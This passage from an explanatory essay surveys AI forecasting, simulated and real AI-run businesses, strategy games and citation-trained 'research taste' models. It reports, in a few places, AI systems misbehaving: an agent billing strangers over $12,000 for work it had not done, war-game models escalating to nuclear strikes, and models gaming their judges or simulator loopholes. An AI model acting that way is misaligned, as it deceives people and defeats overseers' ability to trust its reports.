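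The bots could not have tied the professionals on Metaculus by copying them, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Some bots may have found market prices on similar questions elsewhere, but the professionals could look those up too.

### What goes into a forecasting bot

Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which differ mainly in the language model they use. Each gets the question, a summary of the news and a standard prompt. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the answer could be no or yes. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

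One of these simple bots, built on OpenAI's o1, won the bot tournament in early 2025. By spring 2026 none of them reached the top ten, because other developers had built better systems around similar models. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of search in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each and has several models forecast. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 Metaculus analyses, estimates that a good system of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

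Research seems to be AI's main advantage. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) describes a bot that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the company behind the bot, thinks an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He used to believe machines would fail for lack of judgement, but now thinks people often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do.

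Most of these developers use general-purpose models, and in the early tournaments the choice of model mattered more than anything else. The forecasting skill therefore seems to come largely from other training, although AI companies may also have trained their models on forecasting without announcing it.

### Training on questions with known answers

Developers can also use RL to train a model to forecast. They collect thousands of old questions from forecasting sites, or have a language model write questions from news articles. For each question, they show the model only articles from before the answer was known. The model makes several attempts, each ending in a probability, and GRPO compares their rewards. The reward is −(p − y)², the negative of the attempt's Brier score, where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

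Suppose a model makes four attempts at forecasting an event, giving it probabilities of 40, 60, 70 and 90 per cent, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, averaging −0.155. Training therefore favours 70 and 90 over 40 and 60, even if 60 per cent was the right forecast. This noise in the feedback should average out over many questions, because four in ten such events will not happen, and the high forecasts will then score badly.

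People rarely see enough cases to learn how accurate their probabilities are. Someone who says 70 per cent about events that happen 60 per cent of the time would need about 190 forecasts for a good chance of noticing the error, which would take more than three and a half years at one a week. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 50,000 forecasting questions.

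Many of those questions were open-ended, so the model had to give both an answer and a confidence level. The Brier score barely rewarded finding the right answer to a hard question, because a correct guess made with 10 per cent confidence scores hardly better than a wrong one. The researchers added a separate reward for being correct, which raised accuracy more than the Brier score alone did, without making the probabilities worse.

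Other results are also encouraging, though the gains are mostly modest:

- *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier scores from earlier training on outcomes at 5 to 10 per cent.
- *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the Brier reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. It matched larger frontier models for accuracy and its probabilities were more reliable, according to Xu (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.
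- The company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.
- *FutureWorld* (2026) used questions that were still open and waited for the real outcomes. After eight consecutive days of training, the model made better forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions.

This training can also teach a model bad habits. After enough training, some models drift towards forecasts of nearly 0 or 100 per cent, which *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* treats as a likely sign that they are no longer searching and reasoning properly. Xu warns that rewarding a model according to the one outcome that occurred can teach it to rationalise that outcome. If a coup happens, a forecast that predicted it for bad reasons gets the same reward as one that predicted it for good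 reasons.

### Leaks, shared luck and short horizons

A model trained or tested on past events may already have the outcomes, either from its training text or from a search that returns an article written after the event. Telling it to ignore them doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores between models that had the outcome but answered as if they didn't and models that did not have it.

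Even small leaks matter because the top scores are close. On past ForecastBench questions, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. A system as good as the superforecasters could gain that lead by knowing the answers to about 3 per cent of the questions. The developers found leaks in 1.65 per cent of AIA Forecaster's search results, but one question can involve many searches, so the share of questions affected could be higher.

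Forecasting questions written from later news articles can mislead a model even if no information about the outcome leaks to it. Journalists write more about mergers that go through than about mergers that nobody proposed, so a model trained on such questions may learn that dramatic events usually happen.

Many questions also depend on the same chance events. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasters with a prediction market on 16 races. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101. They had been more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three did. But one national swing to the Democrats could have made all three forecasts look good. If the superforecasters' leads over the market in any two races had a correlation of 0.3, the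 16 races would provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones, by the same formula as for business plans that went through the same recession.

Nearly all the AI results also concern the near future. Metaculus's spring questions closed within about four months, and a system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after its forecasts. Predicting no change works well over such periods. If a president has a 3 per cent chance of losing office each month, the chance of still being in office is 91 per cent after three months and 16 per cent after five years. A bot that has learned to expect little change could therefore forecast very well over three months but very badly over five years.

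Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

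### Is the tie a ceiling?

Low predictability has not stopped AI from matching the best human forecasters. This does not yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform people. They could argue that AI and people have both reached the limit of what can be forecast, but AI might also still be improving and go on to surpass people.

If people and bots had both reached the limit with the same information, they would give the same probabilities, because only one forecast is the best possible. In fact they often disagree. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions in spring 2026, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. For two forecasters with the same average Brier score B,

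score of their averaged forecasts = B − (average of d²) ÷ 4

where d is the difference between their forecasts on a question. If both score 0.10 and they typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts would bring the score down to 0.09. They may disagree because each knows things that the other does not, but a forecaster who knew both would still do better. The tie therefore can't be an exact ceiling, though the room above it may be small.

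The recent trend gives the sceptics some support. The bots gained 19 points between spring 2025 and early 2026. At that pace they would have gained about 8 more by the summer, but they gained only 1. Wilson's figures are compatible with anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 8, so progress has probably slowed, but this is far from certain. The earlier pace may also be an overestimate, since Metaculus thinks the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout 2024 and early 2025.

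These scores measure only the gap between the teams. Professionals use AI too, and in an experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent. If people and bots are both improving, the gap could stay at zero while both get closer to the limit. Metaculus could check this by entering the same bots every season, unchanged, and measuring how much newer bots outscore them.

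People and bots may also make the same mistakes, because the models learned from human writing and their prompts contain superforecasters' rules of thumb. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Shared errors like this would leave people and bots tied at a level of accuracy well below the limit of predictability.

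Researchers can measure irreducible error directly in a world they can replay. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study conditional and causal forecasts. If researchers restarted a saved game 1,000 times and one side won 600 times, the best possible forecast would be about 60 per cent and the lowest possible average Brier score about 0.24. They could then see how close people and AI came to that score, though the lowest possible score may be different for real-world events.

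For real events, the most useful data would be the scores of successive generations of models on the same questions, at horizons from one month to five years. If newer models kept improving at three months but not at five years, that would suggest a ceiling on long-range forecasting. If they improved at both and passed the best teams, the sceptics would be wrong. Human records at longer horizons already exist. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, with horizons from hours to years.

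Five-year forecasts from the 2026 models can't be scored until 2031. Researchers could get an earlier answer by training a model only on text from before 2015 and asking it to forecast events in 2020. But that model would have much less text to learn from than current models, so if it did badly, the cause might be its limited training data rather than the unpredictability of the world.

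## Strategic planning over months and years

Strategy takes more than forecasting, because choosing an action requires knowing what would happen under each option. Past records can support accurate forecasts and still mislead someone making that choice. Suppose struggling companies have a 40 per cent chance of surviving the year and healthy ones 80 per cent, and cutting prices adds 10 percentage points to either. If four in five companies that cut prices are struggling, but only one in five of the rest are, 58 per cent of the price-cutters will survive, compared with 72 per cent of the others. A forecaster who knows only whether a company cut its prices should therefore give the price-cutters lower odds, but a manager who avoids price cuts for the same reason will give up a 10-point improvement in the company's chance of survival.

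Strategists also face rivals who adapt, so a price cut that worked last year may fail once competitors expect it. And strategists see only the results of the choice they made, because they can't rerun the year at the old price to compare.

### Do some executives have a skill for strategy?

If strategic skill made no difference, companies would do about as well under one chief executive as under another, apart from luck. Researchers test this by splitting the variation in companies' results into shares associated with the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. Quigley and Graffin (2017) report in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* that estimates of the chief executive's share have most often been near 15 per cent.

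Luck can produce a figure like this without any help from skill. Take a large group of companies whose results are pure chance, where k chief executives in a row each serve n years. Some will have better years than others, and the differences between them will account for

(k − 1) ÷ (k × n)

of the variation. With four executives who each serve four years, that is 3/16, or about 19 per cent.

The management researcher Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the reported CEO effect was luck. He told Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication, that the average chief executive now serves only four years, which may be too short for good and bad luck to even out. Quigley and Graffin replied that his method substantially overstated the role of chance. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter*, answered that more advanced statistics do not avoid the problem. FORRT's *Toward more accurate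 contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance* records a 2022 replication that again found a large effect, in a much bigger sample. But the replication revisited an existing technique, so it can't settle whether that technique counts luck as skill.

Even a small effect would be worth a lot of money but very hard to detect. Suppose chief executives account for 5 per cent of the variation in yearly results and luck for 50 per cent. Skill would then account for only 29 per cent of the variation in average results among executives with four-year records (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5/4)). A board would need 40-year records to raise that to 80 per cent. Some executives could therefore be much better strategists than others without anyone, including the executives themselves, being able to tell.

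The evidence for skill is clearer among company founders. Lerner (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, reports that founders who had already taken one company public had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding with the next. First-time founders had an 18 per cent chance, and founders who had failed before had 20 per cent. (All of them had backing from venture capital.)

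If founders differed in ability and learned nothing from experience, these figures for successful and first-time founders would imply a success rate of about 15 per cent after a failure (0.18 × 0.70 ÷ 0.82). The actual rate is slightly higher, so founders may learn something from failing, or investors may fund only the more promising ones again.

*Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2009) found that successful founders tended to choose the right industry and the right time again. But some of their advantage may come from reputation. Suppliers and customers may be more willing to deal with someone who seems to have this talent, which would make the next success more likely whether or not the talent is real.

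Venture investors show a similar pattern. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues found in *Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (2006) that experienced investors were better at picking first-time founders who would go on to start more companies. Ramana Nanda and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each extra stock-market flotation among a firm's first ten investments predicted up to an 8 per cent higher rate of flotations later, which is a modest effect for professional investors. The advantage faded with time, and they attributed it mainly to early success bringing a firm better offers.

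### Strategy games

AI has learned superhuman strategy in several games with hidden information. Early examples were poker and the video game Dota 2. In 2022, DeepNash reached the level of human experts at Stratego, a board game in which neither player can see what the other's pieces are (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third among players on the Gravon games site.

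Two newer systems achieved more with much less computing power. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated Stratego player in history. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, built a superhuman system for an online game in which players raise armies and search for each other's base on a mostly hidden map.

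| Game and system | Practice | Result against people |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player poker: Libratus, 2017 | Self-play on a supercomputer | Beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands |
| Dota 2: OpenAI Five, 2019 | About 45,000 years of game time | Beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of over 7,000 public games |
| Diplomacy: Cicero, 2022 | Self-play, plus records of about 40,000 human games with messages | Top 10% of repeat players over 40 games |
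| Stratego: Ataraxos, 2025 | 163 million games | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer |
| Generals.io, 2026 | Seven days on four graphics processors | 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest players |

In self-play, a system learns by playing both sides. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, this can produce a strategy that is hard for anyone to beat, including people the system has never played against. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which could not adapt to him, and he still won only once.

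Diplomacy, the game in the table that most resembles politics, is a harder case because its seven players need allies, whom they may later betray. A system that has played only against itself can settle on conventions that no person shares, and then people will not cooperate with it. Cicero's developers therefore used records of human games to keep its play close to human play. Cicero scored more than twice the human average, but that is not superhuman compared with the best experts.

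### Why games are learnable

These games have fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited replays. Someone who played eight one-hour games of Stratego a day would need about 56,000 years to play as many as Ataraxos did in training, which took one week on 16 processors. Self-play also gives feedback that people seldom get. A general may never find out where the enemy's forces were, but a simulator has the position of every piece. Sokota and colleagues used this information to train a separate model to predict the opponent's hidden pieces.

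With so much practice, even a very late reward is enough. Games of Generals.io lasted about 730 turns in training, and the only reward was for winning or losing. At first this did not work, because a system that moves at random almost never finds the enemy base. So Straka and colleagues started the two bases 2 to 6 squares apart and moved them further apart as the system improved. In a smaller experiment, they gave some copies extra rewards for progress during the game. After a day of training these copies were 150 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, but after two days the lead was down to 90. Delay slowed learning without preventing it, at least while games were cheap. (OpenAI Five's developers did use frequent hand-designed rewards.)

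### Running a simulated company

Researchers now test language models in simulations that are more like ordinary business. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), 16 models each ran a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. They set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. They could not see how satisfied customers were and had to infer it from sales, cancellations and social media.

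Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5's best of three runs ended with $12.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's best ended with $11.3 million, but it went bankrupt in its other two. A simple set of rules with no language model made $15.8 million.

The comparison with the rules is a little unfair to the models. The rules did well partly because Chen and colleagues tried many settings in the simulator and reported the best, while each model had to manage without the results of earlier attempts. The length of the task doesn't fully explain the models' poor results, since no model they tested made a profit over 50 days either, though 50 days may be too few for early spending to pay off.

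A newer model has beaten a set of rules that used only information the model could also see. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 40,000 yuan and 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for the rules, a standard stock-control formula. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. In *CEO Arena* (2026), where companies run by eight models competed for 500 simulated days, a rule-based chief executive came fourth.

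The models' mistakes in *AutoVend* were often basic. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that was not selling when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to restock a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to hand out four units when only three were left, corrected itself, and made the same four mistakes five days later.

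Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that the models learned from experience. Profits grew more slowly near the end than near the start in 13 of 15 runs, even where a model had become better at pricing or avoiding waste. Changes in the weather, holidays and stock may explain some of the slowdown, so it is weak evidence that the models failed to learn. Still, there is no sign in these profits that they learned much.

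None of these tests includes a proper human baseline. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested one person for five hours. On its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra made an average of $15,515 from a vending machine over a simulated year. Andon Labs, which tests AI by having it run businesses, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. No person has shown that this is achievable.

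### Running a real one

Real businesses run by AI have mostly lost money. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff. The agents struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money, plausibly because they were trained on human approval. Within a year, the company had moved on from a vending machine to shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

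Its San Francisco shop opened in April 2026. In August the AI manager, Luna, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan (2026), *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

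The newest models have done no better in a very short test. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of them each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with a loss of only $89, because it spent little and sold nothing.

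That ranking is a misleading measure. A new business usually has to spend before it earns, so judging a manager by profit after three days rewards doing nothing. Developers who trained a model on this measure would teach it to be too cautious. An overly ambitious target can also go wrong. When Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) told models to make as much money as possible in 72 hours, one of them billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, though nobody paid.

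We can't tell from these failures how far AI is behind people, because researchers didn't test human managers with the same budget, premises and rules. Many new cafés lose money, and few people could build a profitable company in 77 hours.

### Wars and investments

A more basic problem with war games is that nobody knows the right answer. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, language models played the leaders of eight fictional countries. All five models, now very old, tended to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. This behaviour is worrying, but the results don't measure strategic skill, because another language model worked out the consequences of each move. Human war games also depend on an umpire's opinion, so a system trained to win them would learn what umpires find convincing.

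Picking investments is easier to score. In *VCBench*, a 2025 benchmark, models read anonymised profiles of founders and predicted which would succeed. Leading venture firms' picks succeed about 2.9 times as often as the market average, and DeepSeek-V3's picks succeeded more than six times as often. But a model can raise its success rate by choosing only a few obvious candidates, whereas an investor has a whole fund to spend and must persuade founders to take the money. The task is also closer to forecasting than to strategy, because the model's choice doesn't affect the company.

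### When the simulator is wrong

Ataraxos and the Generals.io system could apply what they had learned in simulation to real games because their simulators were exact. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in the Generals.io simulator, and every square matched on every turn. They also validated the simulator by playing more than a thousand rated games on the live site.

*AutoVend*'s simulator is unusually realistic for a business test, because Shi and colleagues built it from six months of sales records from 99 machines. It reproduced total sales to within 0.7 per cent, but for individual machines the errors in weekly sales added up to 47 per cent of actual sales, partly because small numbers of sales vary a lot by chance. The researchers chose how prices affect sales and did not check this against real customers.

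An error in the effect of prices may do only limited harm. Suppose sales are proportional to price^(−ε), where ε measures how sensitive customers are to price. The most profitable price is then

cost × ε ÷ (ε − 1)

If ε is 3 in the simulator, an agent will learn to charge 1.5 times the cost. If ε is really 2, it should charge twice the cost, and its mistake will reduce profit by 11 per cent.

A loophole is more dangerous, because a system that searches for the highest score may build its whole strategy around one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model that plays a supplier and rewards an agent for promises the agent could never keep. The best plan in the simulator might then be to promise suppliers anything in return for a discount, which could end in a lawsuit in a real market. How much an agent can gain from the simulator's errors matters more than how often they occur,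 as with the faulty checkers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

Developers can reduce the damage by varying the simulator. If customers are more sensitive to price in some runs than in others, a fixed price no longer works, and the agent has to learn to test prices and respond to the results. That habit should carry over to a real shop even if none of the simulated customers were accurate, but it doesn't help with one-off decisions such as how to respond to an invasion. Developers can vary only the features they think of, so they might simulate a rival that cuts its prices by 5 or 20 per cent but not one that buys the agent's main supplier.

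### Plans that take a year or more

Nobody has yet shown that an AI can make and carry out a real plan over a year or more better than skilled people can. The San Francisco shop will not complete its first year until April 2027. The best evidence so far comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, where GPT-6 Astra stayed solvent and made a profit through a simulated year. This is progress, because most earlier systems could not do it reliably, but a vending machine is a small business with few ways to fail.

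Progress on long software tasks is only indirect evidence of progress in strategic planning. At the current pace, METR's time horizons would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. But these horizons measure how much work a task takes a person, not how long the person waits for results. A plan to enter a new market might need only 50 hours of decisions spread over three years, with customers and rivals reacting in between.

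A fair test would randomly assign similar businesses to AI and human managers and compare the results after a year or more. To have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the success rates of first-time and previously successful founders (18 and 30 per cent), researchers would need about 195 businesses in each group. At $1,000 each, the AI-run businesses would cost $195,000 before computing costs, which a large AI company could easily afford. Hiring 195 capable people to run the other businesses for a year would cost far more. All the businesses would also operate in the same economy, so the result might not hold in a recession.

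## Research taste: learning to pick questions before the answers are in

A scientist choosing a research project gets worse feedback in some ways than a business manager, who at least finds out whether a new product sold. When a project fails, the scientist may not know whether the question was bad, the experiment was badly designed or the idea needed another year. When a project succeeds, colleagues may take decades to recognise its importance. If people can't learn research taste from such feedback, an AI trained on their judgements may pick up their habits without gaining any skill.

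### Do scientists get better at choosing?

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. It measured each paper's impact by its citations over the ten years after publication. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. If physicists learned to choose better questions, their most cited papers should tend to come late.

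The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton had reached a similar conclusion about creative work in general. According to his equal-odds rule, the number of major works someone produces in a period is proportional to their total output in that period, so their success rate does not systematically rise or fall with age.

But some scientists do consistently better than others. Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as

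citations = Q × p

where Q is a fixed number for each scientist and p is the luck of the particular project. On a logarithmic scale, Q had a variance of 0.21 and luck had a variance of 0.93. Q therefore accounts for only 18 per cent of the variation between single papers (0.21 ÷ 1.14), but for 82 per cent of the variation between scientists' averages over 20 papers. The equal-odds rule is compatible with this, since *Strict Equal Odds* (2020) notes that its basic model also allows people to have different success rates.

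Q hardly changed over a career. For 95 per cent of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, chance could explain the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their record. Whatever made some physicists better, they seem to have had it early on. They may have learned it from a supervisor before they published much, or Q may partly reflect a famous university or a large field. Sinatra and colleagues could not identify its source.

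Q also doesn't separate taste from technique. The model treats the choice of project as luck, but a physicist who always chose questions three times as promising as average would have the same record as one who chose at random and got three times as much out of each.

Because luck affects citations so much, learning from them would be slow. Suppose a physicist wants to compare two ways of choosing questions, one of which leads to 20 per cent more citations. By the same reasoning as for the two medical treatments, they would need about 440 papers from each method, and would then have to wait ten years for the citations. Even if one method doubled citations, they would need about 30 papers from each.

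### What reviewers can see in advance

Grant panels judge projects before anyone has the results. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, examined more than 130,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. Better scores still predicted better results after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' previous records, so the panels could tell something about a project's prospects from its proposal. But the effect is small compared with luck, since one standard deviation of luck multiplied a physicist's citations by about 2.6. Li and Agha had no results for the projects that the panels rejected.

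Judging finished papers is easier than picking questions, yet reviewers still often disagree. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review 166 papers, and they disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) later compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citations. It found no correlation among accepted papers, but some among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. The reviewers could apparently recognise weak papers but not tell which of the good ones would matter most.

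Scientists can still learn something about choosing questions. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. A machine-learning researcher can run a small experiment overnight to see whether an idea is worth pursuing. After hundreds of these experiments, the researcher may be much better at choosing the next one. Citation records would hardly show this improvement, because they count finished papers and not the dead ends that an experienced researcher avoids. But overnight experiments provide little evidence about whether the problem itself was worth working on.

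### A judge trained on citations

An AI system can learn from far more research careers than any scientist lives through. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used this advantage to train a model called Scientific Judge. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted online up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had significantly more citations.

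The judge reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks a paper. It gets a reward of 1 if that paper has more citations and 0 otherwise, and GRPO makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. This turns a slow and noisy outcome into a verifiable reward, because the citations have already been counted.

In the tests, the judge saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the right paper both times, so a coin toss for each answer would score 25 per cent. The most accurate version, built on Qwen3-30B, improved on every test:

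| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from up to 2024 (1,000 pairs) | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 (904 pairs) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference (611 pairs) | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (599 pairs) | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A separate version trained only on computer science papers also improved at physics, from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent. Training also raised scores by 8 to 12 points on pairs linked to the same researcher and on pairs about very similar topics, so the judge was not just recognising famous researchers or popular topics.

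GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had none of this training, scored 81.6 per cent on the main test. The judge's lead of 1.1 points is too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 pairs, and GPT-5.4 was 4 points ahead on computer science. GPT-5.4 seems to have learned from its general training most of what the smaller model learned from citations.

These scores overstate how well either model would choose between real projects. Tong and colleagues left out pairs with similar numbers of citations, which are the hardest to predict. The papers from 2025 had little time to collect citations, so predicting their counts is closer to predicting early attention than lasting importance. Most importantly, an abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so a judge can pick the paper with the more impressive result without assessing which question was worth pursuing.

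Mahajan and colleagues ranked 38 papers on RL for language models by how fast they gathered citations, then asked models to predict the ranking from descriptions of each paper's core idea, without its results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. When Gemini could read the full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. The sample is small and the models are now old. A reader of *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about the benchmark, asked whether a human researcher could do well at it. Without human scores, we can't tell whether the models were worse than people.

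### From predicting citations to proposing ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, built on Qwen3-4B, to train a second model, Scientific Thinker. The Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight ideas, for example, an idea that won five of its seven comparisons would get a reward of 5/7.

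After the larger Thinker was trained on 4,000 papers, its ideas beat those it produced before training 81.5 per cent of the time. Its average win rate against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 30.3 to 54.2 per cent, though it still lost to Gemini more often than it won. But the same three models judged these comparisons, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

Another comparison suggests that citations contributed only part of the gain. When Tong and colleagues replaced the trained judge with the ordinary Qwen3-4B model it was built on, the Thinker still beat its earlier version 73.0 per cent of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write proposals that language models rate highly.

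A judge that is correct on 83 per cent of scientists' papers may be much less accurate on ideas from a model trained to get high scores from it. Scientists usually drop ideas that fail, so nearly every paper in the judge's training data describes something that worked well enough to write up. The Thinker can propose an exciting method that could never work, and the training data contains few examples of those. Training rewards the Thinker for whatever the judge scores highly, as it did with the models that learned to mislead their raters.

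### What citations leave out

How often a paper is cited depends on how many people work on its topic as well as on how good it is. Useful software may collect more citations than a deep result in a small field. Tong and colleagues point out that some influential papers receive few citations at first, and a judge trained on early counts would learn to reject them. Projects that nobody attempted also have no citations.

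Even a perfect citation predictor could be a bad guide for science as a whole. Suppose one approach to a disease has a 30 per cent chance of working and another has a 20 per cent chance, however many laboratories try each. If every laboratory chooses the first approach, the chance of a cure is 30 per cent, but if one laboratory tries the second instead, the chance rises to 44 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.8).

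Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a similar conflict in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Tools that help individual scientists can also narrow the range of what scientists study. The models' own ideas could add to the problem. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen (2026) found that strong models produce reasonable ideas, but these cover a narrower range than human ideas and differ from them systematically.

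### Asking experts instead

Developers could train or test models on experts' opinions of proposals instead of on citations. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Each proposal had four readers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

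Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals with large gaps in score. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match its answer key 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched it 60 per cent of the time, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing.

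The low agreement limits how much these judgements can teach. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability a, making mistakes independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53 per cent means that each researcher is right about 62 per cent of the time. On the filtered pairs, agreement of 77 per cent would mean each is right about 87 per cent of the time, so even a perfect judge would match the answer key only that often. If researchers share the same mistakes, their agreement is even weaker evidence of who is right.

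Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed 17 per cent of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, 23 per cent to different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21 per cent to giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. More careful reading could prevent the misreadings, and experiments could settle some of the factual disputes, but researchers couldn't learn from either how much novelty should count.

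The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 also improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal in the first round, so their 77 per cent may be well below what experts could do.

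*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions. Its answer key comes from reviewers' scores for soundness. A high score would therefore show that a model can predict reviewers' scores, but reviewers disagreed about a quarter of the papers in the NeurIPS experiment.

### Whose taste should a model learn?

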